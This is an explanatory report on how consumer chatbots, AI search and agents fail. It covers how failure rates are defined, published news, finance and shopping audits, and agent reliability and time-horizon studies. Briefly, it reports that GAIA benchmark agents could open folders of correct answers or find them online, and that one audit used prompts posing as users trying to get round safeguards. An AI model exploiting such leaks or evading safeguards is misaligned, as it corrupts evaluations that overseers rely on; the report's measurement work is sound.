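# Will today's AI failure rates fall? Forecasting the reliability of consumer AI over 20 to 30 years

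## What is being forecast, and what counts as a failure?

Consumer AI products are programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks for the general public, usually in response to a request in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report of December 2026 relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These products make mistakes that ordinary users notice, such as a wrong date, an invented quotation or an order for the wrong size. Most people expect these mistakes to become rarer over the coming decades. That expectation combines several forecasts, and some could come true while others fail.

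Nearly all of these products are built on a large language model, a program that produces text based on patterns in other text. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of writing, using an algorithm that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Nobody writes in a rule for the capital of Peru or a shop's returns policy. The model uses its weights to generate the answer, and it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, and just as fluently. Most products also choose words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

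Users experience the failures of the whole AI system, and a failure rate for the model alone would miss some of them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other software (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that fetches an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, although no single component seems to have broken.

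Chatbots are the simplest kind of product. AI search summaries reach even more people. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, which answer search queries in a few sentences, have over 2.5 billion monthly users. Voice assistants take spoken requests. Agents take a series of actions to finish a task, such as browsing, filling in forms or running code. For example, Google's Gemini Spark, which Pichai announced in May 2026, runs around the clock on Google's computers and acts on its user's behalf. The difference between chatbots and agents is important for studying failures because a person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it, but an agent may act on a mistake, such as by sending an email, before the person notices.

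### Capability, reliability and the words for error

A system's capability is what it can do at least some of the time, and its reliability is how dependably it does it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the international definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". For agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four parts. Consistency means the same behaviour on repeated runs, and robustness means that performance does not collapse when conditions shift. Predictability is the system's ability to detect when it is likely to fail, and safety concerns how bad the failures get.

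A failure rate doesn't show how predictable the failures are. Suppose that two assistants each get 90% of their tasks right. One always fails at the same 10%, such as tasks that involve time zones, so its owner soon learns not to use it for those. The other fails at random, so its owner has to check everything. A failure rate also combines failures on tasks beyond a system's capability with failures on tasks it usually manages.

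Average scores mostly come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks are convenient because anyone can run them again next year, but they are an imperfect guide to ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better on tests than in real conditions, partly because the tests are narrow and partly because some of the questions are in the training data.

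A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a legal case that Pan and colleagues cite, the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. Many failures are not hallucinations. For example, a search summary can leave out a crucial warning even if every sentence in it is true.

Abstention means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when the system lacks the grounds for an answer, though a customer who needed the answer may well count it as a failure. Good abstention depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model marks as 80% certain are true. Calibration is not enough by itself, because confidence also has to be higher on the right answers than on the wrong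 ones. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and attaches "70%" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to distrust.

### One log, many failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, for a stated kind of use and a stated definition of failure. The number of failures depends on what counts as a failure and how serious it has to be. Uses can be measured in answers, tasks, users or hours. Pan and colleagues point out that a count of failures is not a rate without a record of exposure, such as miles driven, hours worked or calls to a software tool. News stories about AI blunders report failures without that record. They may be accurate and alarming, but readers can't tell from them whether a blunder happens once in ten uses or once in ten million.

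An invented example shows how much these choices matter. In one month, 2,000 customers give a shopping assistant 10,000 tasks to find and order products. The tasks take 80,000 steps (searches, page visits, form entries) and 2,500 hours of running time. The assistant orders the right item in 8,800 tasks. In 700 it stops and hands the task back to the customer. In 450 it proposes a wrong item, and the customer catches the mistake before paying. In the last 50 it buys the wrong item. A reviewer also finds 1,600 faulty steps, many of which the assistant corrected before they did harm, and finds that the 500 wrong items affected 400 customers.

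| What counts as a failure | Failures | Divided by | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty step | 1,600 | 80,000 steps | 2% |
| A task not completed, for any reason | 1,200 | 10,000 tasks | 12% |
| A wrong item, proposed or bought | 500 | 10,000 tasks | 5% |
| A wrong item, proposed or bought | 500 | 9,300 tasks not handed back | 5.4% |
| A wrong item bought | 50 | 10,000 tasks | 0.5% |
| A customer who got at least one wrong item | 400 | 2,000 customers | 20% |
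| A wrong item, proposed or bought | 500 | 2,500 hours | one every 5 hours |

The percentages range from 0.5% to 20%, and all of them are correct. Using the same log, the assistant's maker could advertise that 99.5% of tasks end without a mistaken purchase, and a consumer group could report that one customer in five got a wrong item within a month.

The definition of failure also determines what counts as progress. Suppose the maker tunes the assistant to hand back every doubtful task. Wrong items fall from 500 to 100, and tasks handed back rise from 700 to 2,500. The failure rate drops from 5% to 1% if only wrong items count, but rises from 12% to 26% if every uncompleted task counts. Whether the product has improved depends on how much worse a wrong purchase is than the nuisance of doing one's own shopping.

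A count of failures also leaves out their severity. Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its average severity, and they note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. If the 50 mistaken purchases cost $60 each, the expected loss is 30 cents per task. If one of the 50 is instead a $6,000 payment to a fraudulent seller, the expected loss rises to 89 cents, although the failure rate is still 0.5%. A forecast of frequency alone could therefore come true while people lose more money to AI mistakes.

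The choice of denominator matters just as much in real data. Pichai reported that the Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million in a year, while daily requests grew more than sevenfold. Requests per user therefore roughly tripled. If the failure rate per request had stayed the same, the average user would have run into about three times as many failures. In a survey, more users would probably have said that the app had let them down that month, even though no test of the model could have found a decline in quality.

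Tokens are an even worse denominator. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text. By Pichai's figures, Google's monthly token count rose about 330-fold in two years, from 9.7 trillion to over 3.2 quadrillion. But token counts mostly reflect computing effort and grow faster than actual use, as The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* points out. Many newer models generate a lot of intermediate text before they answer, and that alone could make failures per token fall steeply without benefiting users. Similarly, if each of the shopping assistant's steps were split in two and the 1,600 faults stayed the same, the rate per step would halve.

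### Three claims in one sentence

"AI will get more reliable" can mean that the fixed-test failure rate will fall, so future systems will get fewer of the same questions or tasks wrong than today's systems do. It can mean that the in-use failure rate will fall, so a smaller share of whatever people ask at the time will go wrong. Or it can mean that the total number of failures will fall, so AI systems will give fewer wrong answers and botch fewer tasks overall than they do now.

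Each measure needs different evidence. Anyone with access to a new model can measure its fixed-test failure rate by running an old benchmark. Measuring the in-use failure rate takes a fair sample of real requests and someone to judge the results, and the companies hold most of the requests. Calculating the total requires both the in-use rate and the volume of use. When people say they expect AI to improve, they usually seem to be thinking of their own experience, which is closest to the in-use rate, but the evidence that is easiest to get is benchmark scores.

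The fixed-test rate can fall while the in-use rate stays where it is, for example because people bring harder tasks to better systems, or because the developers have trained on the test. The gap between a rate and a total is simple arithmetic:

total failures = failure rate × number of uses

If people use AI 1 billion times a day and it fails 5% of the time, there are 50 million failures a day. If the failure rate then falls tenfold over twenty years, to 0.5%, while use grows a hundredfold, to 100 billion a day, there will be 500 million failures a day, ten times as many. Spread evenly over the twenty years, the changes look modest. The failure rate falls by about 11% a year, use grows by about 26%, and the number of failures grows by about 12%. The number of failures falls only if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than use grows. In a year like the one Pichai described for the Gemini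 app, the failure rate per request would have had to drop to less than a seventh of its starting value for the number of failures to fall.

A hundredfold rise in use would have to come mostly from more uses per person, because ChatGPT alone already reaches about one person in seven every week. That could happen once an agent works in the background and nobody has to type each request. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day at a failure rate of 4% meets a failure every two or three days. If an agent later carries out a thousand small actions a day for the same person at a failure rate of 0.4%, four of them go wrong daily. The person then has ten times as many failures to deal with, even though each action is a tenth as likely to fail.

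The failure rate and the total number of failures are useful for different decisions, so neither is the true measure of reliability. A patient deciding whether to double-check an answer about a medicine needs the failure rate for questions of that kind. An agency that handles complaints about mistaken purchases needs the total, because its workload depends on it.

### Why 20 to 30 years is a hard span

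A forecast made now for 20 to 30 years ahead covers 2046 to 2056. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 and is four years old. Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, reached a billion monthly users within a year of its launch. Someone in December 2006 forecasting the failure rate of consumer AI could not have named either product, and might reasonably have chosen automated telephone menus. Even if that forecast had been right about telephone menus, it would be of no use today.

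Today's products may disappear in the same way, and much of what we need to check a forecast could disappear with them. Companies close or merge, and their logs may not survive. Once developers withdraw old models, nobody can remeasure the 2026 baseline with a better method. Benchmarks become less useful once every system scores close to 100%, because the few remaining misses may be due to errors in the answer key as much as errors by the systems. Even over short periods, Pan and colleagues argue, evidence about reliability holds only while the system and its conditions of use stay materially the same, and a change of model, tool or instructions requires new tests. All of these will change many times over 25 years.

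Bengio and colleagues find little agreement among experts on whether AI progress up to 2030 will level off, continue at its recent pace or speed up sharply, and they consider the years after 2030 even harder to forecast. What people count as a failure may also change. In 2026 many people put up with having to ask a chatbot the same thing twice. Their children may consider that a failure, and satisfaction surveys would then show no improvement even though the product had improved a great deal.

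The needs these products serve will probably outlast the products. In 2050 people will still want to know whether two medicines are safe together and to get the jacket they ordered in the right size. A forecast of how often such requests go wrong, whatever device or company handles them, has a fair chance of still making sense then if its author also writes down resolution criteria. These are the rules that decide whether the forecast came true.

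## How often do chatbots and AI search give wrong answers, and is the rate falling?

Published failure rates for chatbots in 2025 and 2026 run from a few percent to 90%. Most come from tests run only once, which can't show a trend. Measuring a trend means putting similar questions to the same products again and grading the answers in the same way. The BBC has done this twice with questions about the news. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, has done it many times with false claims.

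### The BBC's two rounds

In December 2024 the BBC put news questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity. Its journalists graded 362 answers and found at least one significant issue in 51% of them. The BBC ran a second round with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, using answers generated in late May and early June 2025. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers both rounds.

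Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part in the second round, in 14 languages. Each put 30 core questions to the free version of every assistant. The questions came from real audiences and ranged from "Where is Elon Musk from?" to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a judgement that the cited source doesn't contain). For each criterion, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind.

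The EBU and BBC warn that this 45% is not directly comparable with the earlier 51%, because the first round involved a single broadcaster. They instead compare the BBC's first-round answers with its 237 answers from the second round, which gives a fall of more than six points.

| Share of BBC answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May/June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 51% | 37% |
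| In accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| In context | 22% | 13% |
| In separating opinion from fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall fall of 14 points is probably too large to be luck. If the answers were independent random draws, its margin of error would be about 8 points either way. The 6-point fall in accuracy issues is less certain, because its margin would be about 7 points. The real margins are wider, because many answers share a question and a hard question can cause several assistants to fail. The BBC's data show that the assistants got better at giving links and background and at labelling opinion, but it's unclear whether they got more facts right.

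The BBC also tested different versions of the products in each round. It used the paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and the free versions of all the assistants in the second. Free versions tend to make more mistakes, so a like-for-like comparison might have shown a bigger improvement. But the BBC also added questions for its own audience in the second round. If these were easier, they would have lowered the error rate even if the assistants hadn't improved.

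ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve. The share of Gemini's answers with accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25%, the largest drop of the four products. Copilot also improved, but Perplexity did not. The average across four products can therefore fall by several points because one company fixed one bad product, an improvement it can make only once.

Gemini had a similar effect on the 45% rate for all broadcasters. 76% of its answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Nearly all of the gap came from sourcing problems, such as missing links or links that did not support the claim. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. If Google had brought Gemini's citations up to its rivals' standard, the overall rate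 could have dropped by about ten points even if no assistant had become more accurate.

All of these answers are now about eighteen months old, so a newer round would help a lot. There seems to have been none by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported on an EBU event in Geneva and still cited the 45% figure from October 2025 as the measure of the problem.

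### NewsGuard's audits and the vanishing refusals

NewsGuard runs a narrower test of whether chatbots repeat falsehoods already in circulation. Its staff write in Lawfare that every month they take false claims from their own database, including claims spread by Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, and put them to the leading chatbots while posing as, for example, a voter or a concerned parent.

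The first audit, in mid-2024, tested ten chatbots on Russian disinformation. Of 570 answers, NewsGuard found 152 that repeated the false claim outright and 29 that repeated it with a disclaimer. Another 245 debunked the claim, and 144 were refusals. NewsGuard's headline rate of 31.75% divides the 181 repetitions by all 570 answers, so a refusal counts as a success. If refusals are excluded, the rate is 42%. If they count as failures, as they might for a user who wanted to know whether a rumour was true, it is 57%.

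EBU and BBC cite a NewsGuard comparison showing that chatbots left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 and none in August 2025, as they started to search the web. Over the same year, the rate of false information nearly doubled. By 2025, about one answer in three was false, according to Euronews (2025), although the false-information rate for French company Mistral's chatbot was 37% in both years.

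By a rough calculation, about half of this increase came from chatbots answering more questions, and half from answering them worse. A rate that nearly doubled to a third must have started at about 18% of all questions. In August 2024 the chatbots answered only 69% of the questions, so about 26% of the answers they gave were false. A year later they answered every question, and 33% of the answers were false. Even the rise from 26% to 33% may exaggerate the decline in quality, because the questions that chatbots used to refuse were probably harder than the ones they answered.

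The trend also depends on the starting month. The rate was about a third in both the first audit and August 2025, but it nearly doubled between August 2024, only weeks after the first audit, and August 2025. The claims tested and the amount of propaganda that chatbots can find online also change between audits. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) notes that propagandists now use AI themselves to produce more articles. NewsGuard's rate could therefore rise even as chatbots improve, if the web they search is getting worse faster.

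The BBC's series has a milder form of the same problem. A test about the news can't stay fixed for long, because the right answers change. In May 2025, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope, a month after his death. One of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer. Such an audit measures how well a product keeps up with the news as well as how much it knows. This brings it closer to the in-use failure rate but makes any change harder to explain.

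### What the 2026 tests found

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started a series that may become the best of all. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They checked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They assessed factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

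Full Fact calls the picture mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. Their mistakes were often about time or place. Some gave an old figure or policy as the current one, and several presented a rule from one UK nation as though it applied in all four. A few also changed their answers from one day to the next. Auditors can't detect this inconsistency if they ask each question only once, and whether they record the chatbot as right or wrong will depend on the day.

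In the summer of 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots and the largest search engines with 30 questions. The questions were based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. In NewsGuard's first audit, chatbots had debunked only 43% of the claims. The two tests used different questions, so the contrast is weak evidence of progress, but it suggests that the deterioration of 2025 has not simply continued.

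Other tests that year found much higher failure rates. In May, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

In September two more studies made headlines, with failure rates of 57% for questions about money and 86% for questions about shopping. Both figures accurately describe what the researchers counted, but neither is the share of answers that told the user something false.

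### The 57%: one missing figure fails the answer

The first number comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, tested 18 models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot families on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn ran each question five times, for more than 10,000 answers in total, and left one retired model out of the headline figures.

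Saturn's graders passed an answer only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline they required. The best model in the test, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, passed 61% of the time. A system can get most details right and still have a failure rate near 40%. Suppose a good answer needs ten separate items, a number invented for illustration, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). Such a failure rate could also fall quickly, since the same model would fail only about one answer in ten if it got each item right 99% of the time.

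Randall also gives Saturn's breakdown of the failures. Missing a required figure, limit or deadline accounted for 18.4%, other kinds of incomplete answer for 37.1%, invented rules for 6.1% and outdated guidance for 2.3%. If those shares apply to the headline rate, about 32 of every 100 answers failed because they were incomplete, three or four contained an invented rule, and one relied on outdated guidance.

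Incomplete answers can still cost users money, and made-up answers, though rare, are worse. *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界 that draws on the Financial Times, describes an answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 about pension tax that could have cost a user £17,500. In another case, a model made up a rule that graduates can stop repaying a British student loan by moving abroad.

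Failure rates varied widely between models. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Among the free models, the rate ranged from 56% for ChatGPT-5.6 Luna to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Difficulty mattered even more. The average failure rate was 46% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 88% on hard questions, where several tax rules interact and the user needs exact figures. Even Claude Opus 5 failed 67% of the hard questions.

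### The 86%: one conflict among forty answers

Product.ai, a startup that checks claims about products, ran the shopping study. It put 220 questions about goods such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each, and collected 8,794 answers (The News International, *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?*, 2026). It found a repeatable factual conflict on 86% of the questions. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reported that the assistants were wrong 86% of the time, but also quoted what counted as a conflict: contradictory prices, old products presented as current, and specifications on which the services disagreed.

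The 86% conflict rate is the share of questions with a conflict among their answers, and each question had about forty answers, five from each of eight versions. With so many answers, a conflict is likely even if errors are rare. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of containing a stray fact, 87% of the questions would have at least one such answer. Product.ai counted only repeatable conflicts, which chance errors would often not produce, and its other results show that the true error rates were higher than 5%. But we can still infer very little from the 86% about how often a single shopper gets a wrong answer.

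Some of the study's other figures are closer to that. Of 913 prices that the researchers could check, 15% didn't match the current listing, and those were off by a median of $300. Among paid versions, the rate of what Product.ai called "costly errors" was 14% for Perplexity, 17% for ChatGPT, 21% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. The free version of Claude had a much higher rate than the paid one, at 44%, while the free version of Gemini was about the same as the paid one, at 56%.

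### Why the numbers are so far apart

Much of the spread comes from how the studies define failure. Four of them report both a broad count and a narrower one, and the two counts differ widely in all four.

| Test | Broad count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| Election questions, May 2026 | 90% of answers failed on accuracy, bias or sources | Nearly 36% contained a factual error |
| Shopping questions, September 2026 | 86% of questions produced a repeatable conflict | 15% of checkable prices were wrong |
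| Financial questions, September 2026 | 57% of answers missed at least one requirement | About 3.5% contained an invented rule |
| News questions, May/June 2025 | 45% of answers had a significant issue | 20% had a significant accuracy issue |

The narrow counts leave out real failures. A pension answer that omits a deadline fails the person who misses it, and a news answer with a false citation misleads anyone who relies on the cited source. A forecast that "AI errors will fall below 10%" has already come true under one of these definitions but is far from true under the others.

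The choice of questions matters almost as much. EBU and BBC list the core questions that caused the most and the least trouble, leaving sourcing faults aside. The assistants gave answers with a significant issue 9% of the time when asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. In the same weeks, the same assistants did so 47% of the time when asked for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 48% of the time when asked whether Trump was starting a trade war. An auditor could have got almost any rate between 9% and 48% by choosing different questions from the list.

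Auditors usually choose questions where a mistake would do harm, which makes sense if they want to warn people. The British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to each of six AI tools and found inaccurate, unclear and risky advice. Few people ask AI tools mostly about these subjects. NewsGuard goes further and builds its questions around known falsehoods, and one type of prompt imitates a malicious user trying to get round the chatbot's safeguards. The resulting error rate is useful for studying propaganda, but it would badly overstate the risk for someone who wants a recipe.

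Failure rates also vary by language. In the same tests, chatbots repeated false claims favourable to China 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots on news from six regional services of the BBC, found that they also did worse in Hindi. A likely cause is their reliance on English sources. Nine of the ten websites they cited most were mainly in English, though only one of the six services publishes in English. A global failure rate therefore depends on which languages people use. If hundreds of millions of new users speak languages that the products handle less well, the average could rise even while the rate for every language falls.

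The organizations behind these figures all had reasons to choose a strict standard and to put the largest number in the headline. Saturn sells AI tools to financial advisers, who compete with free chatbots, and Product.ai's business is checking the kind of claims it found unreliable. The broadcasters want AI companies to give them more control over how assistants use their journalism. These interests don't make the figures false, and few others have paid for tests on this scale.

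### Compared with what?

None of the failure rates above has a human score for comparison, so it is hard to say whether they are bad. A financial adviser who had to answer Saturn's 121 questions in writing, without asking the client anything, would surely leave out some required warnings. The best model's pass rate was 61%, which would be a good reason to avoid it if advisers passed 95% of the time under the same rules. If advisers passed 60% of the time, the model would be as good as a professional, and the study would mainly be evidence about the grading.

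Auditors could compare chatbots with professionals by having professionals answer a sample of the same questions under the same conditions, mixing the two sets of answers, and having graders mark them without knowing which is which. This would be simple in principle, but it would cost more than testing chatbots alone because professionals' time is expensive, and auditors would have to decide which humans to use. According to the 金融界 article, only about 9% of British adults take regulated financial advice. For most of the others, the alternative to a chatbot is a web search, a relative's opinion or a guess.

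NPR's test is valuable because it compares chatbots with what people would otherwise have used, even though that baseline is a search engine and not a person. On foreign propaganda, a user who switched from ordinary search results to a chatbot would have seen fewer uncorrected falsehoods, whatever the chatbot's failure rate was. A user who relied on the AI summary at the top of the results page might have been worse off, depending on the search engine.

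A human baseline would be even more useful for comparisons over decades. Suppose that Saturn repeats its study in 2046, when pension rules have become more complicated, and the models again fail 57% of the time. If advisers failed 20% of the time on the old questions and 50% on the new ones, their scores would show that the test had become much harder and that the models had improved a lot, which nobody could tell from the models' unchanged failure rate alone.

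### Direction and speed

The two repeated series moved in opposite directions over roughly the same period. The BBC's rate of significant issues fell between December 2024 and mid-2025, while NewsGuard's rate of false information rose between August 2024 and August 2025. Both results can be right because the tests used different kinds of questions. The BBC asked mostly ordinary questions, which the assistants had rarely refused even in the first round, when there were 13 refusals. NewsGuard asked questions designed to elicit false claims, and chatbots that had often declined to answer began to answer. This change made the products more useful for people with ordinary questions but riskier for people asking about a hoax.

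Saturn ran its test only once, but the test is better evidence than either series of whether failure rates are falling. According to 金融界, newer models generally did better than older ones. The questions, rules and graders were the same for all of them, so the doubts about changing questions and refusals don't apply. This supports the claim that the fixed-test failure rate falls from one generation of models to the next, at least for British personal finance. It doesn't show whether the in-use failure rate fell.

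The speed of the decline is harder to forecast. A straight line through the BBC's two results falls by 14 percentage points every half-year and reaches zero in about October 2026, yet the products plainly still make mistakes. A curve that falls by the same proportion each half-year is more plausible because it never reaches zero. Over twenty years from mid-2025, it would take the rate from 37% to about one answer in a million. But the 14-point fall has a margin of error of 8 points. If the true fall was 6 points, from 51% to 45%, the same method gives about one answer in 330. If it was 22 points, from 51% to 29%, it gives about one in 22 billion. The forecasts differ this much because the method compounds any error in the first half-year's change forty times.

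Those margins cover only sampling error. A line fits any two points exactly, so two rounds can't show how much the rate varies for other reasons, such as different questions or stricter graders. The second round does offer one clue about this variation. In the same weeks, with the same four free products, the BBC's journalists found significant issues in 37% of answers, while the broadcasters as a whole found them in 45%. Differences between broadcasters in language, extra questions and graders thus moved the result by 8 points, more than half as much as it changed in the six months between rounds.

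Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year. If it keeps asking the same 22 questions every day, it will be able to measure how much the results vary from day to day when no new model is involved, and compare that with the difference between successive reports.

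## Are AI agents becoming more dependable, or only more capable?

An agent that fails less often each year may be no easier to trust if nobody can tell which tasks it will fail. Full Fact found that some chatbots changed their answers from one day to the next. An agent that varied in the same way could book the right train on Monday and then, once its user had stopped checking, book the wrong one on Tuesday.

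Two groups have collected most of the evidence on this question. Researchers at Princeton University run agents through the same tasks repeatedly to measure how much their behaviour varies, and their results suggest that dependability has barely improved. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that agents can finish, and its results suggest that agents are improving extremely fast.

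### Princeton's twelve measures

Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues wrote *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their results for 15 agents are on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which breaks the four parts down into twelve measures:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs end the same way, involve the same kinds of action, follow the same order and use similar amounts of computing.
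- Predictability: calibration, discrimination (whether confidence is higher on the tasks that the agent gets right) and the Brier score, which combines the two.
- Robustness: how well performance holds up when a tool breaks, when data arrives in a different format and when someone rewords the instructions.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks its rules, and how much harm results.

The team used two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service, including charges and refunds. GAIA consists of open-ended questions that often require web browsing or reading attached files.

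The measure of whether runs end the same way has a simple formula. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6 squared, or 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

The team's preprint used the wrong variance formula here. The formula is meant for estimating a whole population's variance from a sample, and it overstates the spread of pass-or-fail results. As a result, every task with mixed results scored 0, so four successes in five counted as no better than a coin toss. Four outside readers reported the error, and the final version corrects it.

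The final version also closes three leaks in GAIA. Agents had been able to open a folder containing the correct answers, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and find copies of the answers online. Other faults made the agents look worse than they were. For example, they failed every task with an Excel file because a piece of software was missing.

After these corrections, the team still finds that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The team added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to its analysis, and all four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

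Accuracy and reliability are on different scales, which makes the gap between their gains look larger than it is. The least reliable agent overall has an accuracy of 17% and a reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable has an accuracy of 75% and a score of 0.87. The most reliable agent's failure rate is 70% lower, and its shortfall from a perfect reliability score is 58% lower. By that comparison, reliability lags accuracy, but not by much. Most of the difference in reliability comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.82.

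The formula for outcome consistency also explains part of the lag. It treats success and failure alike, so an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score. As agents improve from very low to middling accuracy, their score will usually fall, and it will rise only once they succeed at most tasks. The tracker's figures fit this pattern. The agent with 17% accuracy scores 0.80, one with 50% scores 0.55, and one with 79% scores 0.87. If accuracy keeps rising towards 100%, outcome consistency has to rise too.

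Some of the other findings are harder to dismiss. The most accurate agent, at 80%, has a discrimination score of 0.54. This is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Its confidence is therefore almost no help in deciding which results to check. Princeton University reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but that discrimination has stagnated and in some cases got worse. Agents also handle broken tools well but often go wrong when a request is reworded, which happens more often in consumer use. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

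Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes autonomous work needs a success rate between 99.9% ("three nines", or one failure in 1,000 tasks) and 99.999% ("five nines", or one in 100,000). None of the 15 agents has reached 90%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and software scores the results.

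METR fits a curve to each agent's results, with the probability of success p depending on the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The number a reflects the agent's ability, and b is how quickly its chances of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported from METR's evaluation that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortened the horizon by a factor of more than five.

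Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On November 20, 2026, METR published new results that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The working-week figure suggests a 50% horizon of about 40 hours.

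The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Long horizons are also hard to measure because few of the test tasks are long enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used before November were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

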